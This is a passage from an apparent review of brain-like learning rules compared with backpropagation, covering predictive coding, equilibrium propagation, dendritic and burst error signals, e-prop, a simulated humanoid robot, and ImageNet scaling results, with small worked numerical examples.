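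These timings come from ordinary computers, which have to simulate the settling step by step. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley argue that they are misleading for a brain, where all the neurons can adjust at once. *PotentialEP* (2026) makes a similar point about analog hardware, in which the physics of the device could do the settling. But *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* (2025) cites a proof that, even on parallel hardware, no variant of predictive coding that approximates or matches backpropagation can in principle be faster than backpropagation.

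### Whether the two are unified

*Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth* (2026) gives the usual short summary, that predictive coding approximates backpropagation or matches it exactly "under suitable schedules". This is accurate, but the schedule matters. Besides freezing the predictions, researchers can get an exact match by changing each layer's weights at a precise moment during settling. In the chain, w2 would have to change before h moved, and w1 exactly one full step later. Nobody has found a clock in the cortex that could provide this timing.

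It is also misleading to say that the brain's version of predictive coding has turned out to be backpropagation, because the networks in the proofs predict in the opposite direction from Rao and Ballard's model. In that model, higher areas predict sensory input, while the networks in the proofs start from an input such as an image and predict its label. Whittington and Bogacz acknowledge that this may surprise readers who know the original theory. They suggest that their network corresponds only to the part of the brain's route from areas that combine the senses to the area that receives the answer, such as the auditory cortex when a child learns the sound of a letter. They expect a network that predicts in the original direction to learn too, but they chose this direction because it made the comparison with backpropagation easy to analyse.

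The "prediction errors" here reflect surprise, as people often assume, but they are also larger in the parts of the image that most influence the answer. Rosenbaum gave a large image network a picture of a triceratops, which it recognised correctly. The errors were largest on the animal itself, the part that the label should have made most predictable. When he gave it a picture that it confidently recognised as a carousel but set the label to "bald eagle", the errors were much larger overall. He tried only a few pictures, and the network had learned by backpropagation, so these are illustrations and not a systematic test.

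"Unified" accurately describes the mathematics, since a single family of networks includes backpropagation as a special case. But that case is the least brain-like member of the family, so the word does not fairly summarize the evidence about brains. *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits* lists the fixed prediction assumption among the biological problems that a theory has to solve, because learning signals strongly influence the activity of living neurons. The commentators who inferred that artificial and human minds are alike relied on this special case.

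### Prospective configuration

Song, Millidge and colleagues (2024), in *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation*, argue that the effort to make predictive coding match backpropagation was a mistake. To get a match, researchers had set up their networks in what Song and colleagues call an "unnatural way", making the target's influence vanishingly weak or brief so that activity barely changed before the weights did. If the network settles normally, activity changes first, and the weights then change to make the new activity permanent. Song and colleagues call this prospective configuration, because the network settles into roughly the activity it should have after learning.

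In the chain, for example, the hidden value settled at 0.1 and the change in w1 was −0.4. If the learning rate is 1, w1 falls from 0.5 to 0.1, and the next forward pass gives the same hidden activity, 0.1. In backpropagation, the weights change first, and the new activity results from them.

Song and colleagues explain why the order might matter by imagining a bear that sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day it smells the salmon but hears nothing, perhaps because of an ear injury. It should stop expecting the sound but still expect the smell. Both expectations depend on the same hidden unit, so correcting one can damage the other.

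Suppose that the input and all three weights are 1, so the hidden unit and both outputs are also 1. The targets are 0 for the sound and 1 for the smell. The smell has no error, so backpropagation leaves the weight to the smell alone. It lowers the weight to the sound and the weight into the hidden unit, and the second change weakens the smell too. A single learning step that cuts the sound to 0.78 also cuts the smell to 0.88.

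In the predictive coding network, the hidden value settles at two thirds before any weight changes. This is too low to predict the smell correctly, a side effect of correcting the sound, so a positive error appears at the smell output. The weight to the smell then goes up while the other two go down. With a learning rate of 0.3, one step cuts the sound to 0.78, as before, but the smell drops only to 0.96.

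Song and colleagues measure this kind of interference with target alignment, the cosine of the angle between the change in the outputs and the direction of the target. Gradient alignment, by contrast, compares changes in the weights. In the bear example, the step above has a target alignment of about 0.98 for predictive coding and 0.88 for backpropagation. Backpropagation scores lower because it follows the steepest route for the weights, and each layer's change ignores the changes that other layers are making at the same time.

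Target alignment is 1 in a network with no hidden layers. Song and colleagues found that in randomly generated networks, it dropped with depth under backpropagation but stayed much higher under predictive coding. When they trained a 15-layer network to classify images, the error on test images fell faster with predictive coding, and the gap between the two rules was larger in deeper networks. They chose the best learning rate for each rule separately, so a poorly chosen rate for backpropagation doesn't explain the result.

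They also report better results than backpropagation in conditions closer to those an animal faces. These include learning from one example at a time, learning from few examples, learning several tasks in succession, adapting to a changing environment and learning from reward. Developers usually average backpropagation's changes over a batch of examples, which makes training more stable, but an animal has to learn from each experience as it happens.

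"Faster" here means fewer weight updates, not less computing, because each update follows a long period of settling. That trade-off makes little sense for a company with plenty of data and expensive chips, but it could suit a brain, which has limited experience and whose neurons could all settle at once. The evidence for this advantage comes from relatively small simulations, though, and Rosenbaum's failure to train a six-layer network on photographs suggests that ordinary predictive coding can be fragile. There is now more evidence on the separate question of whether it works in very deep networks.

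Song and colleagues also simulated experiments on people and rats involving movement learning, fear conditioning and learning from reward. They report that prospective configuration reproduced patterns of behaviour and neural activity that backpropagation did not. They also note that when an animal expects juice, the juice's arrival quickly changes activity in several areas of the cortex, not only the taste area. These findings are evidence against the idea that the brain holds its activity fixed while it learns. They don't favour predictive coding over other models that also let feedback change the activity of neurons.

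### Whether both rules reach the same minima

If ordinary predictive coding doesn't follow the gradient, it might produce a worse network. In *A Theoretical Framework for Inference and Learning in Predictive Coding Networks*, Millidge, Song and colleagues (2023) set out to prove that departing from the gradient doesn't have to make the network worse.

They first worked out that the hidden values in a linear network settle at a compromise between the forward pass and the activity that would produce the target exactly, which is what a rule called target propagation aims for. In the chain, the forward pass gives h = 0.5, and the output would hit its target of 0 if h were 0. The settled value of 0.1 is a weighted average of the two, with four times as much weight on the second. The weight changes look more like backpropagation's when the input has more influence, and the settled activities look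 more like target propagation's when the target has more.

The proof splits the energy into the loss at the output, which is the only part backpropagation minimizes, and the errors in the hidden layers. In the chain, settling cuts the output loss from 0.5 to 0.02, while the hidden layers' part of the energy rises from 0 to 0.08. Millidge and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, settling can never increase the output loss. The weight changes then reduce it further, given the settled activities. Repeating the two stages should therefore bring the network to a critical point of backpropagation's loss, where the slope is zero.

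This holds under three conditions:

- The learning rate has to be small enough.
- The hidden values have to reach a resting point every time.
- When settling starts, the pull of the hidden errors must not be strong enough to push the output loss up.

The last condition is easy to meet, because the hidden errors are all zero if settling starts from a forward pass. The condition that settling finishes is harder to meet. Settling did not finish in some of Rosenbaum's tests when the steps were too large, and an animal may not have time for it to finish before something new happens.

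According to the introduction to the proof, these networks converge to "the same minima as BP". This is a little stronger than the theorem, which is about critical points. A critical point can be a minimum, but it can also be a saddle, which is level at that point but slopes down in some directions. Backpropagation has the same limitation. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that both rules will find the same minimum when there are several.

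In the chain, backpropagation and predictive coding reach different minima. With very small steps, both take w1 to 0, but backpropagation leaves w2 at about 1.94 and predictive coding leaves it at about 1.99. Both networks then output 0 for every input, so the difference doesn't affect their behaviour. If larger networks had many ways of fitting the training data, networks at different minima could give different outputs for new examples.

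The experiments by Millidge and colleagues fit the theorem. When they trained a network on a single MNIST digit, the loss fell to zero and backpropagation's gradient became zero to within the computer's precision. With 500 digits, both became very small but then stopped shrinking, perhaps because the learning rate wasn't small enough. On the full set of digits, predictive coding and backpropagation learned at a similar speed and reached similar accuracy, although their weight changes pointed in clearly different directions throughout training.

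## Learning from nudged activity, dendrites and memory traces

Predictive coding gives every value unit a separate unit to hold its error. A network can do without these extra units if the target changes the network's ordinary activity and each synapse responds to the change. In *Equilibrium Propagation*, Scellier and Bengio (2016) turned this idea into a learning rule that gives the exact gradient when the change is very small. Other models keep the error in a separate part of each neuron, or in the pattern of its spikes. To handle errors that arrive long after the activity that caused them, a rule called e-prop uses a fading trace of past activity at each synapse.

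### Comparing two resting states

An equilibrium propagation network has connections in both directions, so activity flows up from the input and back down from the output until it settles. As in predictive coding, the activity settles where an energy is lowest, but here the energy is lower when units joined by positive weights are active together.

Each training example has two phases. In the free phase, the input stays fixed and the network settles without any target. In the nudged phase, a weak pull of strength β draws the output towards the target, and the disturbance spreads back through the hidden layers until the network settles again. Each weight then changes in proportion to:

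(product of its two units' activities after the nudge − product before the nudge) / β

This rule is local because each synapse needs only the activity of the two neurons it connects, measured twice. Scellier and Bengio proved that as β approaches zero, the rule follows the exact gradient of the squared error in the free phase.

The smallest example is a single unit with activity s, input x, weight w and target t:

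energy = ½s² − w · x · s

cost = ½(s − t)²

Without a target, the energy is lowest at s = wx. In the nudged phase, the unit minimises the energy plus β times the cost, which is lowest at s = (wx + βt)/(1 + β). Multiplying both activities by x, subtracting the nudged result from the free one and dividing by β gives an estimate of the gradient:

estimate = x(wx − t)/(1 + β)

The true gradient is x(wx − t), which is 1 when x and w are 1 and t is 0. With β at 0.1, the nudge moves the unit from 1 to 0.909, and the estimated gradient is also 0.909. With β at 0.01, the estimate is 0.990.

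The estimate is too small because the nudge reduces the error it is meant to measure. Later versions correct most of this by also nudging the output away from the target. With β = −0.1, the unit settles at 1.111. Dividing the gap between the two nudged activities by 0.2 gives 1.010, which is off by 1% instead of 9%. The remaining error shrinks with β² instead of β (Lin, Bal and Sengupta, 2025, *Scalable Equilibrium Propagation via Intermediate Error Signals for Deep Convolutional CRNNs*). According to *Dendritic Neural Networks with Equilibrium Propagation* (2026), the correction is particularly useful in deeper networks, which need accurate feedback to learn stably.

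The difference can be much larger than in the one-unit example. *Symmetric Equilibrium Propagation for Thermodynamic Diffusion Training* (2026) reports a small simulation of physical hardware in which nudging in one direction gave a gradient alignment of −0.73 with backpropagation, so the weights moved mostly the wrong way. Nudging in both directions gave +0.77. A network can't simply use a tiny nudge, because the variance of the gradient estimate in the simulation grew as 1/β², so halving the nudge strength β quadrupled the variance.

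*Finite-Nudge Equilibrium Propagation in Thermal Ensembles* (2025) defends larger nudges on different grounds, arguing that they give the exact gradient of a different objective rather than a biased version of backpropagation. In the one-unit example, that objective is the usual loss divided by 1 + β, so both have their minimum in the same place. In a larger network, the two objectives can differ in more than scale.

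### Matching weights and long settling

A hidden unit shows why the connections need the same strength in both directions. The usual two-weight chain won't work here, because with w2 = 2 each trip from h to y and back would multiply the activity by four, and the network would never settle. Suppose instead that x = 1, w1 = 0.75 and w2 = 0.5, with w2 acting in both directions:

h = w1 · x + w2 · y

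y = w2 · h

The network settles at h = 1 and y = 0.5. If the target is 0 and β is 0.1, the nudge lowers y to 0.441, which lowers h to 0.971 through the feedback connection. The estimated gradients are 0.29 for w1 and 0.72 for w2. The true values for this looped network are 0.33 and 0.83, so the estimates are a little small but point in almost exactly the right direction.

Now suppose the feedback weight is −0.5 while the forward weight stays at 0.5. Lowering y would raise h, and the rule would move w1 the wrong way. Equilibrium propagation therefore still has the weight transport problem. Scellier and Bengio call the requirement for symmetric weights "troubling". They hope symmetry could emerge from learning, since networks that learn to reconstruct their inputs often develop it even when it isn't imposed.

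The other main drawback is that the network is slow to settle. Scellier and Bengio trained networks with one, two and three hidden layers on the MNIST digits. All three eventually made no mistakes on the training images and got 2% to 3% of new digits wrong. But the free phase took 20 steps with one hidden layer, 100 with two and 500 with three. To save time, they stored the resting state for each training image and started from it the next time that image came up. A brain could hardly do this, because it almost never receives exactly the same input twice.

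The experiments also did not meet the conditions of the proof. Scellier and Bengio set the strength of the nudge to 1, which would halve the estimate in the one-unit example, and stopped the nudged phase after four to eight steps. They also had to use different learning rates for different layers, from 0.128 for the first weights in the deepest network to 0.002 for the last. They suspected this was because the networks never settled exactly. The results show that the rule can work under rough conditions on an easy task, but not how well it works in the exact limit.

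Lin and colleagues found that in deeper networks, the input fades on its way up and the nudge fades on its way down, so the middle layers barely learn. They added teaching signals to these layers in two ways. One method gave some middle layers their own readouts and compared these with the correct label. The other compared the layers' activity with the answers of an already trained network, and a seven-layer network taught this way classified 89.67% of the CIFAR-10 test photographs correctly. Both methods are useful for engineering, but it is unclear where a brain would get a trained teacher for its intermediate areas.

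A synapse must also store the free-phase product until the nudged phase ends. *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025) describes a variant, continual equilibrium propagation, that avoids this by letting the weights change throughout the nudged phase. Scellier and Bengio had already suggested a similar rule, in which a synapse keeps multiplying the sending neuron's activity by the rate at which the receiving neuron's activity is changing. If both directions of a connection share their changes, the total is the difference between the free-phase and nudged-phase products.

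### Predictions followed by outcomes

Equilibrium propagation grew out of contrastive Hebbian learning, which holds the output exactly at the target in the second phase instead of nudging it. In the looped chain, holding y at 0 lowers h to 0.75. The weight changes are −0.25 and −0.5, and their gradient alignment is about 0.997. Holding the output is riskier in a large network with many resting states, because it can push the network into a completely different one. The difference between the phases is then no longer a small correction, and learning usually gets worse. A small enough nudge avoids this by keeping the network close to its original resting state.

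Both methods need something to present a target at the right time. The neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly, who derived a rule of this type from backpropagation in 1996, thinks the brain gets its two phases from prediction. In *This is how the Neocortex Learns* (2026), he argues that the cortex first settles into a prediction and then receives the outcome. The difference between the two states approximates the error gradient, and no neuron has to represent it separately.

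O'Reilly locates this process in the connections between the cortex and the pulvinar, part of the thalamus, a relay structure deep in the brain. Many ordinary inputs from higher cortical areas produce a prediction in the pulvinar. A few unusually strong inputs from lower areas then fire in bursts, about every 100 to 200 milliseconds, and replace the prediction with what actually happened. The full cycle takes roughly 200 milliseconds. If this is right, the bursts provide the switch between phases that critics of backpropagation could not find in the cortex.

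The synapses would detect the change through two enzymes that respond to calcium. One strengthens the synapse and the other weakens it. If the strengthening enzyme responds faster, it will dominate when activity is rising, and the weakening enzyme will dominate when activity is falling.

O'Reilly cites an experiment in which Jang and colleagues (2026) drove pairs of connected neurons in a laboratory preparation. Both neurons fired at one rate for 100 milliseconds and at the same or a different rate for the next 100, and the researchers repeated the pattern ten times:

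| First half | Second half | Effect on the synapse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25 spikes per second | 50 | Stronger |
| 50 | 25 | Weaker |
| 25 | 25 | No net change |
| 50 | 50 | No net change |

A simple Hebbian rule would predict the most strengthening in the last case, which has the most activity. The rising and falling patterns contain the same amount of activity, so the order of that activity must cause their opposite effects. This is good evidence that some synapses respond to change, but it doesn't show that changes in a living cortex represent errors. Equilibrium propagation predicts the same four results, because it also compares the product of the two activities before and after.

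O'Reilly argues for a much stronger conclusion, that his is the only current theory that works computationally, fits the brain's circuits and explains the chemistry. He calls this conclusion "deliberately provocative". Part of his argument is that backpropagation is the only method known to train very capable networks. This is a reason to look for something similar in the brain, but engineers' success with an algorithm is not evidence that evolution found it. The weight transport problem also remains a difficulty for his theory.

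### Errors held in dendrites

A separate part of the neuron could also hold the error. A pyramidal cell has basal dendrites near its cell body, which mostly receive input from earlier areas, and apical dendrites further away, which mostly receive feedback from later areas. *Dendritic cortical microcircuits approximate the backpropagation algorithm* (Sacramento, Bengio and colleagues, 2018) presents a model in which the apical dendrites hold the error while the cell continues its normal activity.

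Feedback from a later area contains that area's ordinary activity as well as any error. In the model, inhibitory interneurons in the same layer as the pyramidal cells learn to predict the ordinary part and cancel it. When nothing unexpected happens, the pyramidal cells' apical dendrites are silent. When a teaching signal changes the later area's activity, the cancellation no longer matches the feedback, and the difference is the error.

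In the original two-weight chain, h is 0.5 and y is 1. With a feedback weight of 2, the apical dendrite receives a signal of 2 from the output, and the interneuron cancels it with −2. Suppose a teacher then pulls y down to 0.9. The feedback falls to 1.8 while the interneuron still sends about −2, so the apical dendrite is left with −0.2. If a tenth of this reaches the cell body, h falls from 0.5 to 0.48. The basal dendrite still predicts 0.5 from the input, and the synapse from the input changes by the difference:

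change in w1 = (0.48 − 0.5) × 1 = −0.02

change in w2 = (0.9 − 1) × 0.5 = −0.05

This leaves out the small further changes that follow as activity goes around the loop. If w1's learning rate is ten times w2's, the changes are −0.2 and −0.05, as in the backpropagation step from the same starting point.

The model runs continuously, without separate phases, and all its synapses can change at any time, including those that carry feedback and those that cancel it. Sacramento and colleagues contrast this with an earlier dendritic model by Guerguiev and colleagues, which compared activity in the apical dendrite with and without the teaching signal. The Sacramento model also needs fewer specialised cells than predictive coding, because a pyramidal neuron can hold both its activity and its error.

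The mathematical match with backpropagation requires very weak feedback and feedback weights that equal the forward weights. Sacramento and colleagues avoided the second requirement in their simulations by using either fixed random feedback, as in feedback alignment, or feedback that learned to reconstruct the earlier layer's activity.

Weak feedback is a problem in deep networks because the error shrinks at every layer. If each layer passes on a tenth of the error, the correction five layers below the output will be about 100,000 times smaller than at the output, unless large weights make up for it. A higher learning rate can compensate in a formula, but in a real neuron it would also amplify the noise.

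The model's interneurons also have to learn. Each one receives a weak teaching signal from a single pyramidal cell in the next layer, which keeps it matched to the feedback it has to cancel. Sacramento and colleagues acknowledge that this one-to-one pairing is restrictive. They cite experiments showing that this type of interneuron receives feedback from higher areas, but those experiments don't establish the one-to-one pairing. Recordings from dendrites in living animals are a better test of whether the signal left after cancellation behaves like an error.

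### Errors carried by bursts

A neuron can also send two messages through the same axon if single spikes and bursts (short, rapid groups of spikes) carry different information. In 2021, Payeur and colleagues proposed a learning rule in which feedback to the apical dendrites changes how often a neuron bursts, and this change serves as the teaching signal for the neuron's synapses.

For example, suppose a neuron is active ten times in a second, and three of those events are normally bursts while the rest are single spikes. If feedback raises the number of bursts to four, the recently active synapses onto the neuron get stronger, and if it lowers the number to two, they get weaker. The neuron still produces ten events, so a later area that responds the same way to a burst as to a single spike would receive the same forward signal. A fall below the usual proportion of bursts can represent a negative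 error, as a fall below a baseline firing rate can in other models.

This would let a neuron signal both its activity and its error through what seems to be a single output. It requires some connections to pass on bursts and others to pass on all events alike from the same spike train. Bursts must also be neither too rare nor too common, since a neuron that never bursts can't signal a decrease. At the *28th Annual Computational Neuroscience Meeting* (2019), Vercruysse and colleagues noted that bursts in one type of pyramidal cell occur at a low but consistent rate. They proposed that inhibitory neurons keep the rate in this range by controlling activity in the dendrites.

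*Thalamocortical bursts encode reward contingencies and drive associative learning* cites simulations and mathematical work as support for the idea that bursts can guide learning without disturbing perception. But bursts may also have other functions. Researchers have linked bursts from the thalamus to the cortex with sensory processing and the brain's general state, so finding bursts during learning would not be enough to show that they carry errors.

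### Carrying a trace forward in time

These rules can send an error down through layers of neurons, but they don't explain how a synapse could learn from events seconds earlier. Backpropagation through time does this by storing the network's whole history and working back through it. Bellec, Scherr and colleagues (2020), in *A solution to the learning dilemma for recurrent networks of spiking neurons*, reorganised the calculation so that most of it runs forwards in time.

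They proved that the gradient for the weight from neuron i to neuron j is a sum over time steps t:

gradient for wⱼᵢ = Σₜ Lⱼᵗ · eⱼᵢᵗ

The learning signal L measures how much the total loss would rise if neuron j's output at that moment were slightly higher. The eligibility trace e measures how much that output would rise if the weight had been slightly higher all along, counting only effects that pass through neuron j's own internal state. The trace contains no information about the error, so the synapse can keep it up to date before the error is known.

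The proof regroups the terms of backpropagation through time. The usual method takes each moment when the synapse delivered a signal and follows the consequences from there. Bellec and colleagues instead take each moment when the neuron produced an output, and collect all the earlier signals from that synapse that still affected the neuron. For a simple spiking neuron, this collection is a running total that decays:

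εᵗ = α · εᵗ⁻¹ + zᵢᵗ⁻¹

eⱼᵢᵗ = ψⱼᵗ · εᵗ

Here z is 1 if neuron i has just fired and 0 otherwise, and α is the fraction of neuron j's internal voltage that carries over from one step to the next. A spike has no useful slope, so ψ is a smooth substitute for the slope that is largest when neuron j is close to firing. The trace is therefore high when neuron i fired recently and neuron j was near its threshold, much like the flags in theories of learning from delayed rewards.

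So far, the only approximation is the substitute slope. The ideal learning signal is hard to compute because a spike may affect the loss later by changing what other neurons do, and those effects haven't happened yet. The practical rule, e-prop, replaces it with each output's present error, multiplied by a feedback weight from that output to the neuron.

### The influences that e-prop drops

Two neurons with smooth activities are enough to show what is missing. Neuron A receives an input of 1 at the first step, through a weight of 1, and keeps half its activity at each step, so its activity is 1 at the first step and 0.5 at the second. Neuron B copies A's activity one step later, so its activity at the second step is 1. The output at the second step is the sum of the two activities, or 1.5. The target is 0.5, so the error is 1.

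Raising the weight into A would affect the output in two ways. A's own memory contributes 0.5 to the gradient and the route through B contributes 1, for a total of 1.5. In terms of traces and learning signals, the calculation looks like this:

| Step | Eligibility trace | Ideal learning signal | Signal in e-prop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1, through B's later activity | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
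| Gradient | | 1.5 | 0.5 |

At the first step, the error that will reach the output through B doesn't exist yet, so e-prop has nothing to multiply the trace by. At the second step, the trace preserves the influence that went through A's own state, but not the influence that went through B. E-prop still moves the weight in the right direction here. But if B reversed the sign of A's activity, and the target were lower so that the error was still 1, the true gradient would be 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. E-prop would still calculate 0.5 and move the weight the wrong way.

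An exact method that runs forwards in time has existed since the 1980s, but it has to track how every weight affects every neuron. Bellec, Scherr and colleagues (2019) point out in *Biologically inspired alternatives to backpropagation through time* that the number of multiplications per step grows with the fourth power of the number of neurons. For 1,000 neurons, this is on the order of a trillion, compared with about a million for e-prop. With the exact method, each synapse would also need information about neurons all over the network. E-prop is local because it leaves out the effects of weights on neurons across the network.

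How much this matters depends on the task and on how long a neuron's state lasts. A simple model neuron loses most of its voltage within tens of milliseconds. But many real neurons adapt, becoming harder to fire after each spike and recovering much more slowly. Bellec and colleagues cite estimates that about 20% of neurons in the mouse visual cortex and 40% in the human frontal lobe adapt, with effects that can last up to 20 seconds. In their model, this slow recovery also makes the eligibility trace last longer.

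They tested e-prop on a task from rodent experiments. A simulated animal runs along a corridor, sees a series of cues on its left and right, and later has to turn towards the side that had more cues. Each trial lasted 2.25 seconds, but the learning signals were zero until the last 150 milliseconds, more than a second after the cues. E-prop solved the task, though it learned somewhat more slowly than backpropagation through time. Networks without adapting neurons failed to learn the task even with backpropagation through time.

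Bellec and colleagues then inserted extra layers of neurons between the network that remembered the cues and the output. The main version of e-prop could no longer learn the task, but backpropagation through time still could. The network's neurons could now influence the output only through other neurons, and e-prop leaves out the part of the gradient that captures this indirect influence.

On tasks without this obstacle, e-prop performed nearly as well as backpropagation through time. Networks trained with it learned to recognise speech sounds in recordings of 630 American speakers. With reward prediction errors added, e-prop also trained networks to play the video games Pong and Fishing Derby from screen images. This version combines each synapse's trace with its neuron's own learning signal and multiplies the result by a global reward signal, so each neuron gets more specific feedback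 than a dopamine broadcast alone would provide.

The feedback weights raise the familiar question of how a neuron gets the right error. The version closest to the exact gradient sets them equal to the output weights. Other versions use fixed random feedback weights or train them alongside the output weights, and all three solved the corridor task. Bellec and colleagues suggest that several known signals could deliver errors in the brain, including dopamine, whose signals vary more between groups of neurons than people once thought. They also cite an electrical response in the human brain that accompanies mistakes and can appear before there is any sensory evidence of them.

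E-prop predicts that if a neuron's recent history affects its firing for a long time, the eligibility traces at its synapses should also last a long time. Experimenters could test this, and finding such a relationship would support e-prop's account of the traces, even if the learning signals turned out to work differently.

### Balancing a humanoid robot

The closest match between e-prop and the exact gradient comes from a network that learned to control a robot. Atwi, Roux and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Humanoid Robot H1-2 With a Simulated Biologically Plausible Network*, simulated 512 spiking neurons arranged like a laboratory culture of brain cells. The network controlled 12 of the robot's joints and learned by imitating an expert program that could already walk. The researchers compared e-prop with three alternatives: backpropagation through time, a rule that used spike timing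 and one global reward signal, and a network in which only the connections to the output could learn.

E-prop's update had a gradient alignment of 0.99 for the connections among the neurons and 1.00 for the connections to the output. The 1.00 is unsurprising, because a weight leading directly to the output doesn't affect the error through other neurons. The 0.99 is more impressive, because e-prop leaves out part of the gradient for the connections among the neurons.

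The simulated robots then tried to stay upright for ten seconds while following commands to move:

| Learning method | Average share of the ten seconds before falling |
| --- | --- |
| E-prop | 100% |
| Backpropagation through time | 98% |
| Output connections only | 44% |
| Spike timing with a global reward signal | 11% |

The difference between the first two is within run-to-run variation. The poor result for the global reward signal supports the argument that each neuron needs its own error signal, although a different reward-based rule might have done better.

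In simulation, the robots stayed upright better than they followed velocity commands. With e-prop, the error in the robot's velocity was 0.71 metres per second, while the average commanded speed was only 0.77. On the real robot, the e-prop network took steps but fell within three to nine seconds in every trial. The network trained by backpropagation through time also fell after a few seconds, so the failure probably came from the difference between the simulator and the real world rather than from the learning rule.

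One network of this size doesn't show that e-prop usually follows the gradient so closely. The expert supplied the correct action 50 times a second, so the network rarely had to connect an error with something it had done much earlier. Only about 6% of the possible connections between neurons existed, and the output depended directly on the neurons' activity. Both features probably reduced the importance of the routes through other neurons that e-prop leaves out. E-prop failed in the corridor task with extra layers, where those routes were essential.

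Both methods in the comparison also used the same smooth substitute for spikes, so the alignment doesn't test how good that substitute is. Atwi and colleagues don't report how the alignment changed during training, which altered connection strengths so much that only 3% of the initially strongest synapses were still among the strongest at the end.

The e-prop network sent errors back using the same weights that led to the output, so it did not have to solve the weight transport problem. Atwi and colleagues acknowledge that a real culture of neurons has no known way to deliver a separate error signal to each cell. The study shows that local traces can replace almost all of the backward calculation through time in one network, provided something else delivers the right error to each neuron.

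## How close the approximations are, and how far they scale

In the robot experiment, e-prop's gradients aligned closely with backpropagation's (0.99), which is one sense in which a learning rule can approximate backpropagation. Researchers also use the term when the two match only in an idealised limit, or when they produce equally accurate networks. Most of the results so far come from small networks, and a rule that does well on handwritten digits can fail on photographs.

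### Four meanings of "approximates"

The claim that a rule approximates backpropagation can mean at least four things:

- The match is exact in a limit. Equilibrium propagation's estimate approaches the true gradient as the nudge approaches zero.
- The gradient alignment is positive. Feedback alignment usually gets there early in training, even if it starts by pushing some weights the wrong way.
- Training comes to rest in the same places. Ordinary predictive coding does this under the conditions of the theorem by Millidge and colleagues.
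- The trained networks are equally accurate. Feedback alignment and backpropagation did about equally well on the MNIST digits.

A learning rule can pass one of these tests and fail another, and positive alignment is especially easy to overrate. For a small step, the error falls by roughly the step length times the gradient length times the alignment. Any positive alignment therefore guarantees progress if the steps are small enough, but progress may be slow, and the network may not find the same solution as it would with backpropagation.

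Suppose a single unit has to recognise cows from two inputs. The first is 1 if a photograph contains horns, and the second is 1 if it contains grass. In the training photographs, every cow has horns and stands on grass, and the photographs without cows contain neither. Both weights start at 0, and the output should be 1 for a cow.

Gradient descent raises the horns weight and the grass weight equally until each is 0.5. A rule that changes only the grass weight, by the same amount as gradient descent would, ends with a horns weight of 0 and a grass weight of 1. Its gradient alignment is about 0.71 at every step, and both networks end up making no errors on the training photographs. But with a learning rate of 0.1, gradient descent cuts the error below 1% in 21 steps, while the other rule needs 44. Given a photograph of a horned cow on a beach, the network trained by gradient descent outputs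 0.5 and the other outputs 0.

Low alignment can slow learning much more than this. If the error landscape curves equally in every direction, the largest possible reduction in error per step is proportional to the square of the alignment. A rule with an alignment of 0.1 can then reduce the error by at most a hundredth as much per step as backpropagation could.

### Bias, variance and depth

A gradient estimate can be wrong because of bias or variance. Bias is the error that remains after averaging many estimates, and variance measures how widely individual estimates scatter around their average.

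Weight perturbation, a form of trial and error, has no bias (for very small nudges) but high variance. It nudges all the weights at once in random directions, measures how the loss changes, and multiplies that change by the direction of each weight's nudge to estimate the gradient. In the original two-weight chain, the true gradient is 2 for w1 and 0.5 for w2. If both weights go up, the loss rises at a rate of 2.5, so the estimate is 2.5 for each. If w1 goes up and w2 goes down, the loss rises at a rate of 1.5, so the estimates are 1.5 and −1.5. Reversing both nudges gives the same estimates. The estimates average to the true gradient, 2 and 0.5, but half of them would move w2 the wrong way.

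Every extra weight adds noise, because each weight's estimate includes the effects of all the other nudges. The alignment of a single estimate is typically around 1 divided by the square root of the number of weights, or about 0.0002 for a network with 23 million weights.

Fixed random feedback, by contrast, adds no noise but is biased, and repeating an example many times does not correct the bias. The network can only adapt to it, as the forward weights do in feedback alignment. In equilibrium propagation, a smaller nudge reduces the bias but increases the variance.

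Errors in the feedback also compound with depth. If each layer turned the error signal in an independent random direction, with a cosine of 0.9 between the signals before and after, the cosine with the original signal would be about 0.35 after ten layers and 0.005 after fifty. Real networks can do better. In Akrout and colleagues' 50-layer network with weight mirrors, independent errors of 12 degrees per layer would have turned the signal by about 70 degrees, but it was never off by more than 25. Still, tests on networks with two or three layers reveal little about what will happen in a deep one.

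### ImageNet in 2018

In *Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures* (2018), Bartunov, Santoro and colleagues ran what they believed was the first test of brain-like learning rules on ImageNet, which has 1,000 kinds of object. They compared backpropagation with feedback alignment and several versions of target propagation. In target propagation, feedback connections learn to reverse the forward computation, so they can turn the desired output into a target activity for each layer, which that layer then learns to produce.

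The tested networks kept the local connections of a convolutional network but not its shared weights, because there is no evidence that neurons can keep their weights identical. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, some of the brain-like learning rules came close to backpropagation. On ImageNet, the top prediction was wrong for 71.43% of test images with backpropagation, 93.08% with feedback alignment, and 98.34% with the best version of target propagation. Random guessing would be wrong 99.9% of the time.

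One difficulty for target propagation is that a label carries little information. The label "dog" is the same for every dog, so it is hard to compute from the label what the hidden layers should have done with a particular picture. Bartunov and colleagues added 512 outputs that carried more information about each picture, and the version of target propagation without backpropagation improved a lot on CIFAR-10.

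They called their results "largely negative" but thought it was too early to rule these methods out. The rules were sensitive to their settings, and engineers had spent years finding architectures and starting weights that suited backpropagation. They didn't test direct feedback alignment on ImageNet because its connections from the output to every hidden unit did not fit in the computer's memory. Even backpropagation did poorly in this network, which the researchers had shrunk to reduce the computation. A year later, Akrout and colleagues nearly matched backpropagation on ImageNet by letting the feedback weights learn. That suggests fixed random feedback was a large part of the problem, although their networks did share weights.

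### Replacing fixed feedback with small networks

Direct feedback alignment has a further problem in deep networks. Suppose the layers after a hidden unit turn its activity h into an output of h², and the output is too high. If h is 1, h should fall, but if h is −1, h should rise. A fixed feedback weight pushes h in the same direction both times, so the push is wrong in one case whatever the weight's value.

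*Nonlinear Direct Feedback Alignment for Scalable Backpropagation-Free Training* makes the general argument that fixed feedback weights, even learned ones, can't match backpropagation's feedback in every state of a nonlinear network. Backpropagation's feedback depends on the network's current activity, because the same small change has different effects in different states.

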